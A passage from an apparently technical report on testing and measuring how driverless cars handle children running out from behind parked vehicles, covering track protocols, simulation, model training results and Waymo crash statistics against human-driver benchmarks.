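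But hard braking hurts people. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites US workplace-safety records, obtained by the news site TechCrunch, that list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The injured people were testing cars for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, the firm that employs Waymo's testers reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking.

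The reports give no mileage, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate. They also cover only employees, so they do not show how often passengers are hurt. Some of the braking was a response to false detections, which a lower approach speed would not prevent. But if the children really were in the way, the car was right to brake, and the question is whether it could have approached more slowly.

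Braking also puts people behind the car at risk. The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles ran into the back of two of its vehicles that had braked suddenly. A rider who follows one second behind at 25 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car if both vehicles brake equally hard. Under RSS, the rider would be responsible for following too closely, but that does not protect the rider.

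Slowing early reduces these dangers as well as the danger to the child. Braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 1.6 seconds from 25 mph and in just under one second from 15 mph, and the car will need to brake that hard less often at the lower speed. To slow from 25 mph to 15 mph by the first parked van at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it has to start braking about 27 metres before the van.

### When slowing down looks like an invitation

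Slowing early has a drawback besides the delay, because pedestrians respond to it. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024), psychologists at the University of Iowa and their colleagues asked adults and children aged 8 to 12 to cross a virtual street in front of a driverless car. The car sometimes stopped for them, either gradually or abruptly. For one group, a light on the car's roof changed from red to green early, while the car was still approaching. For a second group the light changed late, and a third group had no light signal.

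Both children and adults waited longer to step out when the car braked abruptly. Without a light signal, children tended to start crossing before the yielding car had stopped. They took gradual slowing to mean the car would stop, an overreliance the researchers call concerning. According to the University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes* (2024), nearly 100 children took part, and those shown the green light early entered the road on average 1.5 seconds sooner than those shown it late. The researchers advise manufacturers to have the signal turn on only once the car has stopped.

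This lends some support to the drivers who, as Abele and colleagues suggest, avoid slowing near a child for fear of inviting the child to cross. A child on the opposite kerb cannot tell whether a car slowing for a parked van is going to stop. The study did not test this case directly, since the car that slowed went on to yield. The finding also does not apply to a child who runs out without looking.

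The risk that a child will misread a slowing car is a reason to slow down in a particular way, not to keep up speed. If a child does misread the car and steps out ten metres ahead, a car that has slowed to 15 mph can stop, but one still doing 25 mph cannot. Where possible, the car should finish slowing before a waiting child can see it and then hold a steady speed, so that there is no change for the child to misread. Otherwise, the planner should treat any child at the kerb who may have noticed the car slowing as about to cross, and be ready to stop.

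## Testing: simulation, track and road

Developers need to know whether a car slows down near places where a pedestrian could be hidden from view, and whether it stops if someone comes out. They cannot test this with real children, so they work in four stages: simulation, a test track with moving dummies, public roads with a human supervisor in the car, and driverless service. Mistakes have more serious consequences at each successive stage, so it makes sense to find as many failures as possible early.

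### What each stage can establish

A simulator can run thousands of variants of a child running into the road without endangering anyone, which makes it the best place to find where a car begins to fail. In the simplest simulators, engineers give the planning software a perfect list of the objects around the car. This tests the car's decisions but not its ability to detect a child. More elaborate simulators also test the perception software by generating camera images and lidar readings. In both kinds, a good result shows only that the software works with the sensors, brakes and people as the engineers modelled them.

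Track tests use a real car, with real sensors, brakes and computing delays. A crew has to reset the pedestrian dummy after every run, so only a small part of a catalogue of scenarios can be tested. Track runs are therefore most useful as a check on the simulator. Engineers choose some variants at random and others close to the point of failure, record the simulator's prediction for each, and compare it with what the car does.

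The car then drives on public roads with a trained supervisor ready to take over. This shows whether it recognises real school streets and how often it brakes unnecessarily, but gives very little evidence about dart-outs, because they are rare and the supervisor ought to brake without waiting to see what the car does. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a car would make about 10,000 passes along rows of parked cars for each child who ran out. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

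Approach speed is much easier to measure on the road. A developer can record it every time the vehicle passes a row of parked cars, whether or not anyone is hidden there, so they can collect thousands of measurements near schools and check whether the vehicle slows as designed.

Driverless service is the only stage that shows how the car and its remote support behave with nobody on board to step in. A developer should start on a few streets during limited hours, and decide beforehand which events would halt the service. The cars would have to drive an enormous distance to provide an estimate of the rate of rare injuries, so most of the evidence about pedestrians darting into the road has to come from the earlier stages.

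### Child dummies on the track

Carmakers already run track tests with child dummies, though the tests are for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, describes its test in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The US test is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The current text, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In both tests, a child dummy with moving legs comes out from behind two parked vehicles on the near side of the road.

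| | Euro NCAP, July 2026 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 10–60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Speed of the dummy | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Light | Day and night | Daylight only |
| Parked vehicles | A larger one, then a smaller one nearest the child, 1 m apart | Two dummy cars, 1 m apart |
| Space between the tested car and the parked vehicles | 1 m | At least 1.15 m |
| Child's path | 1 m beyond the last parked vehicle | 1 m beyond the last parked vehicle |
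| Where the child would meet the car's front | 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across | The middle |
| Pass mark | Points that fall as impact speed rises | No contact |

Euro NCAP gives a car partial credit if it hits the dummy slowly. At a test speed of 60 km/h, a car earns full marks for no contact, three quarters for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half for up to 20 and a quarter for up to 30. The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact point. For the obstructed child, Euro NCAP picks five combinations at random to check by day and another five by night, of which three are from the standard range and two from a slightly harder one.

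Euro NCAP can also vary the scene. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes versions in which the child starts a metre closer, walks out between the two parked vehicles, or comes from behind the larger one. In another, the dummy moves 3 km/h faster. These variations make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one arrangement.

Under the US rule, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself, in either order, without touching the dummy at any speed in the range. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the obstructed test, so testers should use the amended text.

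Manufacturers do not have to comply with the rule yet. Most have until September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend this to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* notes that the new dates are in a notice of proposed rulemaking, so they are not final, although NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

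Both dummies move at 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second. Euro NCAP calls its dummy a running child, but it moves more slowly than the walking pedestrian in the simulations by Graubohm and colleagues. The low speed makes the test much easier. In the US layout, the parked cars are 2.2 metres from the path of the tested car's centre. If the tested car has a sensor in the middle of its front and moves at speed v, a child moving at speed c is in view for about 2.2/c + 1/v seconds before impact.

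At 50 km/h, the car covers 23 metres in the 1.7 seconds that the child is in view. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 14 metres, which leaves nine metres, or two thirds of a second, to respond. If the child ran at 3 metres per second, the time in view would fall to 0.8 seconds and the distance to 11 metres, so the car could not stop before the child's path even if it braked instantly. Passing this test therefore shows that the sensors and brakes work well together, but it is little evidence of how the car would handle a child who is actually running.

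### Why braking tests do not measure anticipation

In the US test, the car must hold its speed to within 1.6 km/h from four seconds before the expected impact until it gives a warning or begins to brake. Euro NCAP similarly requires the car to stay at the test speed until its safety system intervenes. These rules make sense for an ordinary car, because a human driver chooses the speed and emergency braking is a last resort. They also make the results repeatable.

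For a driverless car, however, the test rules prevent the behaviour that matters most, which is slowing down in advance. At 25 mph, a car travels about 45 metres in four seconds. A car that slowed gently to 15 mph before the first parked car, as described earlier, would start braking within that distance, while the testers have to keep its speed constant. A car earns credit for braking hard from 50 km/h but none for arriving at 25 km/h. The track also has no school or crossing guard, so a cue-based system has nothing to recognise.

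The test is easy to adapt. The ADS should take control well before the parked vehicles and choose its own speed. Engineers should record whether the car hits the child dummy and how fast the car was going when the dummy first came into view. They can then repeat the run with a school sign, a group of child dummies on the pavement or a line of waiting cars to see whether the approach speed changes.

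A car could pass this adapted test by crawling everywhere or not moving at all. Engineers can catch this with a paired test, repeating each run with everything the same except that nobody comes out. The car should still slow for the parked vehicle, because someone could be behind it, but should then carry on. If the car slows only in the runs where a child is about to appear, some cue in the test, such as a shadow or a flaw in the simulated image, is revealing the child.

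The US rule includes a rough check of this kind, in which the car drives at 80 km/h between two parked cars and must not brake sharply by itself. If a system brakes especially strongly, Euro NCAP can ask for evidence that it gives few false alarms. Neither check matches the street and speed of the obstructed child test closely enough to be paired with it.

### Searching for failures

A simulator that works through every combination in a catalogue spends most of its time on cases that are either easy or hopeless. Searching for the boundary between them is more efficient. Suppose a simulated car avoids a child who runs at 2 metres per second and hits one who runs at 3. The engineer tries 2.5 next, and keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary. Five runs locate it to within about 0.03 metres per second.

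Halving works only if a faster child is always harder to avoid, but a very fast child may have crossed before the car arrives. When several values vary at once, engineers use software that uses the result of each run to choose the next values. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) reviews several such methods. Adaptive Stress Testing searches random disturbances for those that cause a failure. AdvSim alters the paths of other road users while keeping them physically plausible, and STRIVE searches a learned model of traffic for realistic scenes that end in a collision.

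Most of these methods alter road users that the car can detect, but Tan and his co-workers look for the most damaging road user who could have been hidden all along. Their software places possible vehicles and pedestrians in the hidden areas, traces each one back in time, and discards any that the car should already have detected. Checking 20 earlier frames rather than one removed about 22% of the possible pedestrians. The software then looks for movements that would lead to a collision if the car kept to its planned path, lets the car choose its best response, and favours the movements that still leave the car worst off.

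In six of eight recorded traffic scenes, the search found a hidden road user who would have collided with the car on its planned path, though the car could have avoided the collision. Such cases are useful because they reveal something the developer can fix. The search allows only movements that obey traffic law, so an engineer would have to relax that limit to study dart-outs. It also tested a planned path and a limited set of responses rather than a complete driving system.

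A search of this kind shows that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen. A failure that requires a child sprinting at 6 metres per second through a half-metre gap may be real and still matter less than a common one. To estimate a rate, engineers can use importance sampling, in which they deliberately run too many of the rare, dangerous cases and then correct for it. If p(x) is how often a set of values x occurs on real streets and q(x) is how often the engineers chose to test it, each failure counts with the weight

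w = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose 1% of children who run out do so at more than 3 metres per second, and a car hits 20% of these fast children but only 0.1% of the others. In 1,000 ordinary simulation runs, about ten would involve a fast child, too few for a reliable estimate. If 500 of the runs involve a fast child instead, about 100 of those would end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The other 500 would produce 0.5 collisions on average, each with a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated collision rate is (100 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.3%.

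The correction is only as accurate as the value of p. If 5% of real children run that fast, the true rate is about 1.1%, nearly four times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The estimate can also jump with a single extra collision involving a slower child, because each of these counts 99 times as much as a collision with a fast child.

### Simulated pedestrians who react

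Many simulated pedestrians follow a script or a recording and keep walking whatever the car does. This is adequate for simulating a child who runs out without looking, but it is a poor test of what happens when someone hesitates at the kerb, starts to cross and then turns back.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that responds to traffic. At each step, the model receives information about only some of the nearby vehicles, with errors in their distances, and uses it to estimate their motion. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement takes effect after about a third of a second. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards that balance safety against delay and effort, so they did not have to write a rule for how large a gap in traffic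 is acceptable.

The trained model reproduced ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people. For example, it accepts smaller gaps after a long wait, and may run forward or step back if a car gets too close. By the researchers' count, the standard pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, reproduces three of the ten. The trained model also starts crossing earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly, so a developer could use it to look for cases where a car slowing for a parked van leads a pedestrian to step out.

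The reactive model represents an adult at a marked crosswalk. The simulated pedestrian's eyes are 1.6 metres off the ground, above the heads of most schoolchildren, and it assesses the traffic before crossing. Lowering the eye height would not be enough to represent a child, because children also notice less and judge approaching cars less well. Researchers would have to refit the model to observations of children and check it against observations they had not used for fitting. Until then, a scripted runner with measured speeds is a better test of dart-outs than the reactive model, which is better suited to pedestrians who look first.

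### Training on pedestrians who never appeared

Engineers can also use generated cases to train a car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that did this for pedestrians coming out from behind parked vehicles. The experiment used three publicly available driving models: AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which build on vision-language models and output a path for the car, and LAW, a planner without a language model.

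The researchers reconstructed 140 real street scenes in three dimensions from recordings, then added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian to each. They used 100 scenes for training and 20 for choosing between versions, and kept 20 for the final test. That test contained 200 events, 160 with adults and 40 with children. The child figures were 1.1 to 1.4 metres tall, and most pedestrians moved considerably faster than the dummies used in track tests, which move at 5 km/h.

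A simple rule-based driver provided the example to copy. It slows gently, at 2 m/s², to 4 m/s (9 mph) before its front bumper reaches the parked vehicle. If a pedestrian comes out, it brakes after half a second, stops a metre short and waits until the way is clear. Each event is paired with another that has the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. In that version, the rule-based driver slows in exactly the same way, passes the vehicle at 4 m/s and speeds up again.

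After each round of training, the researchers measured how often the model failed at four levels of difficulty and generated more new examples at the levels where it failed most. They first used open-loop testing, in which the model produced plans at fixed moments while the rule-based driver controlled the car, so the plans did not affect what happened next. After five rounds, the share of collision-free plans around the time the pedestrian appeared rose from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive.

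Almost all of this came from slowing down earlier. The researchers also checked whether, once the pedestrian was in view, a model planned to travel at least a metre less than in the paired run. AutoVLA did so in only 12% of pairs and ReCogDrive in 19%. Both models had learned to approach more carefully but had hardly learned to brake for the pedestrian.

The paired runs are necessary because collision scores alone can favor the worse model. Before the extra training, 97% of LAW's plans avoided a collision, by far the best score of the three. But LAW also braked unnecessarily at every check in the runs without a pedestrian, because it was barely moving. When the researchers trained ReCogDrive without the paired examples, its collision-avoidance score rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress along an empty street fell from 67% to 22% of the rule-based driver's.

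In closed-loop tests, the model's own plans control the simulated car, so early mistakes affect what happens later. The researchers ran 163 of the pairs this way. They also gave each model two further rounds of training in which the rule-based driver corrected it in situations its own driving had led to. The table gives the results before and after each kind of training. A run counts as a safe passage only if the car gets past the point of conflict without hitting anything or leaving its route.

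| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress when nobody appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | None added | 35.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% | 97.8% |
| AutoVLA | Closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% | 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive | None added | 43.6% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| ReCogDrive | Closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
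| LAW | None added | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| LAW | Open-loop | 0% | 22.7% | 98.5% |
| LAW | Closed-loop | 1.8% | 42.3% | 96.2% |

AutoVLA's open-loop score more than doubled after the open-loop training, but its collision rate also doubled. A plan that looks good at one moment may be of little use once the car has to keep driving from the situation the plan creates, so a developer should not accept open-loop scores as evidence of safety.

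Finally, the researchers installed ReCogDrive in a full-size van. In an empty car park, they used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. The van passed the dummy safely in one run out of five with the original model, four with the open-loop version and two with the closed-loop version. The closed-loop version had been best in the simulator, but with it the van was still travelling at 4.4 metres per second when the dummy appeared, compared with 2.9 with the open-loop version. None of the three models stopped the van completely.

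Five runs are too few to rank the models. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as one against four would still arise by chance about one time in five. The recorded speeds are more informative because they fit the finding in simulation that the improvement came from the approach. The van's computer also took about 0.8 seconds to produce each plan. At 4 metres per second, the van travels more than three metres in that time, so even a better braking plan could have come too late.

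The experiment supports training a car to slow down before anyone appears, with paired runs to keep it from driving too cautiously. It does not show that any of these models is fit for a school street. The final test left out the hardest dart-outs, because every pedestrian came into view at least 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Even without those cases, the best version of ReCogDrive hit about one pedestrian in 20.

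### What a run of successes is worth

Suppose a car completes n test runs without a failure. If the true chance of failure is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule overstates the limit when n is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

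| Clean runs | The failure rate could still be as high as | Where such a number comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Euro NCAP's daytime checks of the obstructed child test in the standard range |
| 5 | 45% | Each version of ReCogDrive in the van |
| 40 | 7% | The child events in the final test by Luo and colleagues |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | |

Three hundred runs without a failure support only the claim that the car fails in fewer than 1% of cases. If one of the 300 runs fails, that limit rises to about 1.6%. For a fleet that encountered ten dart-outs a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a collision every ten days.

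The limit also applies only to the mix of cases the engineers drew the runs from. If all 300 runs used a dummy moving at 5 km/h in daylight, they provide no limit for a child running at 3 metres per second at dusk. The engineers have to state the mix beforehand and choose the runs from it at random.

It is easy to overestimate how independent tests are. If a simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, repeating one run 300 times counts as one test. The final test by Luo and colleagues had 200 events on only 20 streets, and a car that copes with one event on a street will probably cope with others there, so they calculated the uncertainty using streets as the units. In the worst case, where events on the same street always turn out alike, 200 events without a failure count as only 20, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 14%.

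A test run without collisions also loses its value as evidence if it repeats tests the developer has already used to fix the software. Suppose a developer runs 300 variants, fixes the software after eight collisions, and runs the same 300 again without a collision. The second run shows that the fix worked for those eight cases. To claim a collision rate below 1%, the developer needs to run 300 new variants without a collision.

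### Good results from poor tests

Simulated children can be too easy to avoid. They may run at a steady speed, never fall, or stand out from the background more than real children do. Luo and colleagues removed generated training events if an ordinary detector failed to recognise the figure as a person. This removes badly drawn figures, but it may also remove realistic children whom detectors tend to miss. If a developer filtered a final test the same way, the test would become easier.

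Engineers can check a simulation by comparing each step with real measurements. For the child's movement, they need recordings of real children running, including how they accelerate and change direction. For the sensors, they can place a child dummy behind a real parked car and compare the distance at which the sensors first detect it with the simulated distance. For the brakes, they can compare measured and simulated impact speeds. A simulator that is good enough for a saloon in daylight may be poor for a van at dusk, so engineers should state the conditions in which they have checked it.

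Euro NCAP's scoring checks simulation results against track tests. A manufacturer may base its predictions on simulation, and these are then tested in random track runs, with a tolerance of 2 km/h in impact speed. If only one of three runs matches its prediction, the manufacturer keeps a third of the points for that part if the predictions came from an accepted simulation, and none if it stated them without one. Predictions from a simulation that does not meet Euro NCAP's criteria are scored as if they had been stated without one.

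Training on the test scenarios is harder to spot, because it can happen unintentionally. If engineers check the test results every week and keep whichever version scores best, they gradually fit the software to the test, even if they never copy a test case into the training data. The usual protection is a sealed set of cases used only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues kept such a set and split the scenes by original recording, so that the same street scene could not appear in both the sealed set and the rest of the data.

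Their division still has a gap because the library had only eight child figures, so the same figures probably appeared in both training and the final test. A stricter division would also reserve some of the figures, parked vehicles and patterns of movement for the final test. For a commercial developer, it would be better still if an outside assessor wrote the sealed cases and replaced them after each use.

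An average score can also hide poor performance with one group of pedestrians. In a test with 160 adults and 40 children, a car that avoids 90% of the adults but only 20% of the children scores 76% overall. A car that avoids 76% of each group scores about the same, but the first car is far more dangerous outside a school. The main collision-free rates in the study by Luo and colleagues combine adults and children, so they could hide such a difference.

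A car could fail every obstructed child test in the Euro NCAP consumer rating and still score 97.5 out of 100 for crash avoidance. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, those tests, including the night runs and the variations, are worth 2.5 points, while frontal collisions account for 60.

A developer can stop a high score in one group of test cases from making up for a low score in another by setting a separate pass mark for each group that matters, such as children in daylight, children after dark and people lying in the road. Each group then needs enough runs of its own. To claim a failure rate below 1% for children after dark, the developer needs about 300 independent runs with children after dark, all without a failure.

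## What crash records can show about rare events

Once cars drive on public roads without supervisors, crash records can reveal harm that the tests missed. A few dozen crashes are enough to compare a fleet's total harm with that of human drivers. Crash records are much less useful for measuring the harm from a single rare scenario, which may cause one crash or none in hundreds of millions of miles.

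### What companies have to report

In the United States, the data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the rules in force since June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is struck, someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle is towed. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car did the striking.

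The order does not cover near misses or require companies to report mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate for any other company.

Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall must come from the 2025 amendment, because companies previously had to report almost any contact. Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which the amendment affects much less, changed far less. It was 0.71 per million miles up to December 2025 and about 0.6 over the miles added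 by June 2026.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's driverless cars had in their first 271.3 million miles, through the end of June 2026, with the number Waymo would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
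|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo publishes the pedestrian counts, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which allows for chance in Waymo's crashes but treats the figure for human drivers as certain. That figure is far from certain, so Waymo's method for estimating it matters.

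Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rates from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, it divides the human drivers' injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

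Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet with an average record look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers.

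The human crash-rate benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has no such benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A fleet can have a much lower crash rate than the benchmark for all drivers and still perform worse than a careful and competent driver in some situations.

### An independent check

For the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the ADS in use, 22% definitely or possibly met that standard. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81%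 lower.

The study was too small to show much about pedestrian risk. It found one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected for average drivers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 97% lower than that of average drivers to 69% higher.

Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers are still useful for checking Waymo's larger total. The data include 18,723 police-reported pedestrian crashes in 222 billion miles, or 0.084 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.34 per million miles, about four times as high.

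The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap, and differences in San Francisco probably explain much of the rest. For injury crashes of all kinds, the two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles once the IIHS figures are raised by the same 47%. In San Francisco, the IIHS figure comes to 1.9 per million miles and Waymo's to 6.7. The IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where the company's cars spend most of their time. This weighting is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the result.

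Even at the lower IIHS rate, with no correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven crashes would be 69% fewer, with an interval from 37% to 88%. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, but there is good evidence of a reduction under either one.

Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on what people tell the police. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars.

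Injury comparisons can favor driverless cars because they often have nobody inside to be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared 2021–2024 federal reports from all companies with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars barely affect the pedestrian figures, because a pedestrian is outside the car either way.

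### Why there is no valid rate for children

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study separates pedestrians by age. Federal reports include at least one collision with a child, the one in Santa Monica (NHTSA report 30270-13850). NHTSA counts it as an injury, so it is presumably one of the seven injuries in Waymo's total.

The count of one contact in 271.3 million miles is a minimum, so dividing it by the mileage does not give a valid rate. Counting the rest would require reading the companies' written descriptions, nearly all of which are partly redacted. Teoh and colleagues found 39 reports of crashes involving pedestrians in their four years of data, which covered all companies and included cars with supervisors.

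Even complete descriptions might not mention a pedestrian's age. Jang found that descriptions did not mention police involvement in at least 46% of the crashes where another part of the form named a police agency. A field for the pedestrian's age group would be much more reliable.

A complete count would also need a suitable denominator, because dividing by total mileage would understate the risk near schools for a fleet that rarely drives there. Miles driven on school streets at drop-off and pick-up would be better, and the number of times a car passes a child near the road would be better still. A developer could estimate both from its own logs, but matching figures for human drivers would be hard to get.

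### What a record of zero would prove

Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles without killing a child pedestrian. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its rate of such deaths is 3 divided by 270 million, or one per 90 million miles.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the human rate. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, about one per 45 million miles. That figure includes victims of all ages, inside and outside vehicles, so child pedestrians can only be a small part of it. Neither the IIHS nor the Waymo benchmark gives their share, so there is no matching human rate for child pedestrian deaths or serious injuries.

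As an illustration, if drivers across the United States killed 200 child pedestrians a year over 3.2 trillion miles, the rate would be one death per 16 billion miles. The upper limit on the fleet's rate would be almost 180 times as high. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 98% chance of driving 270 million miles without such a death. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers would take about 48 billion miles with no such deaths, or more than 200 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

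Deaths of all kinds are more common, but there is still little data on them. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times lists three involving Waymo cars, and none of the cars appeared to be at fault. Even if the list is complete, a fleet with the average human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

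### How a good total can hide a bad scenario

A driverless fleet could injure 92% fewer pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance and still be three times as bad as they are when a child darts out near a school. If one of the 93 pedestrian injuries expected from human drivers involved such a child, the fleet would injure three such children. If it injured only four other pedestrians, its total would be seven, the same as Waymo's.

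The crash record might not reveal the defect. Even if the fleet handled dart-outs as well as human drivers do, chance alone would produce three or more of these injuries about 8% of the time.

Waymo's own results vary by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These categories are broad, and all pedestrian crashes fall into one, whether a child ran out from behind a van or an adult crossed in plain view. Crash data also omits any defect that has not yet caused a collision, so reports of cars passing stopped school buses are useful even when nobody is hurt.

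The total still matters. In the imagined example, replacing the fleet with average human drivers would spare two children but injure 88 other pedestrians. That difference should weigh heavily in deciding whether to allow driverless cars on the road at all. But the developer can usually fix the defect and keep the benefit, so a good total is a poor reason to delay the fix. Who bears the remaining risk also matters, because children near a school gain little from an improvement that mainly protects people in other cars.

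### When the software, the streets or the company change

Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software, and the company says that dividing the miles between versions would weaken the statistics. How much this matters depends on the question. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles, so 8.8 million miles without a pedestrian injury would show that a new version injures pedestrians less often than average human drivers do. If the whole fleet used that version, it would cover those miles in a little over two weeks.

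It is much harder to detect that a new version is worse than the last one. Waymo's cars have had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, which works out to about 1.3 in a quarter like the spring of 2026. If an update doubled the rate, the average would rise to 2.6. Three or more crashes would then occur in about half of quarters, but they would also occur in about one quarter in seven if the rate had not changed. Crash records would be far too slow to reveal a fault that affected only dart-outs, so a developer should test each update on those scenarios before releasing it.

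Results may carry over to a new city if its streets and weather are similar. Waymo had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of its five reported areas, which suggests that its cars behave fairly consistently. But none of these areas gets much snow. The percentage reduction compared with human drivers is a less reliable guide, because it also depends on how often people crash in each city. Waymo's injury rate was lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but its percentage reduction was also smaller (71% versus 90%).

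Changes in operating hours matter particularly for children. Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, so its cars may have done more of their driving at night, when fewer children are out. If a service that had mostly run in the evenings began operating at school drop-off, its earlier record would be of little use for estimating the new risk.

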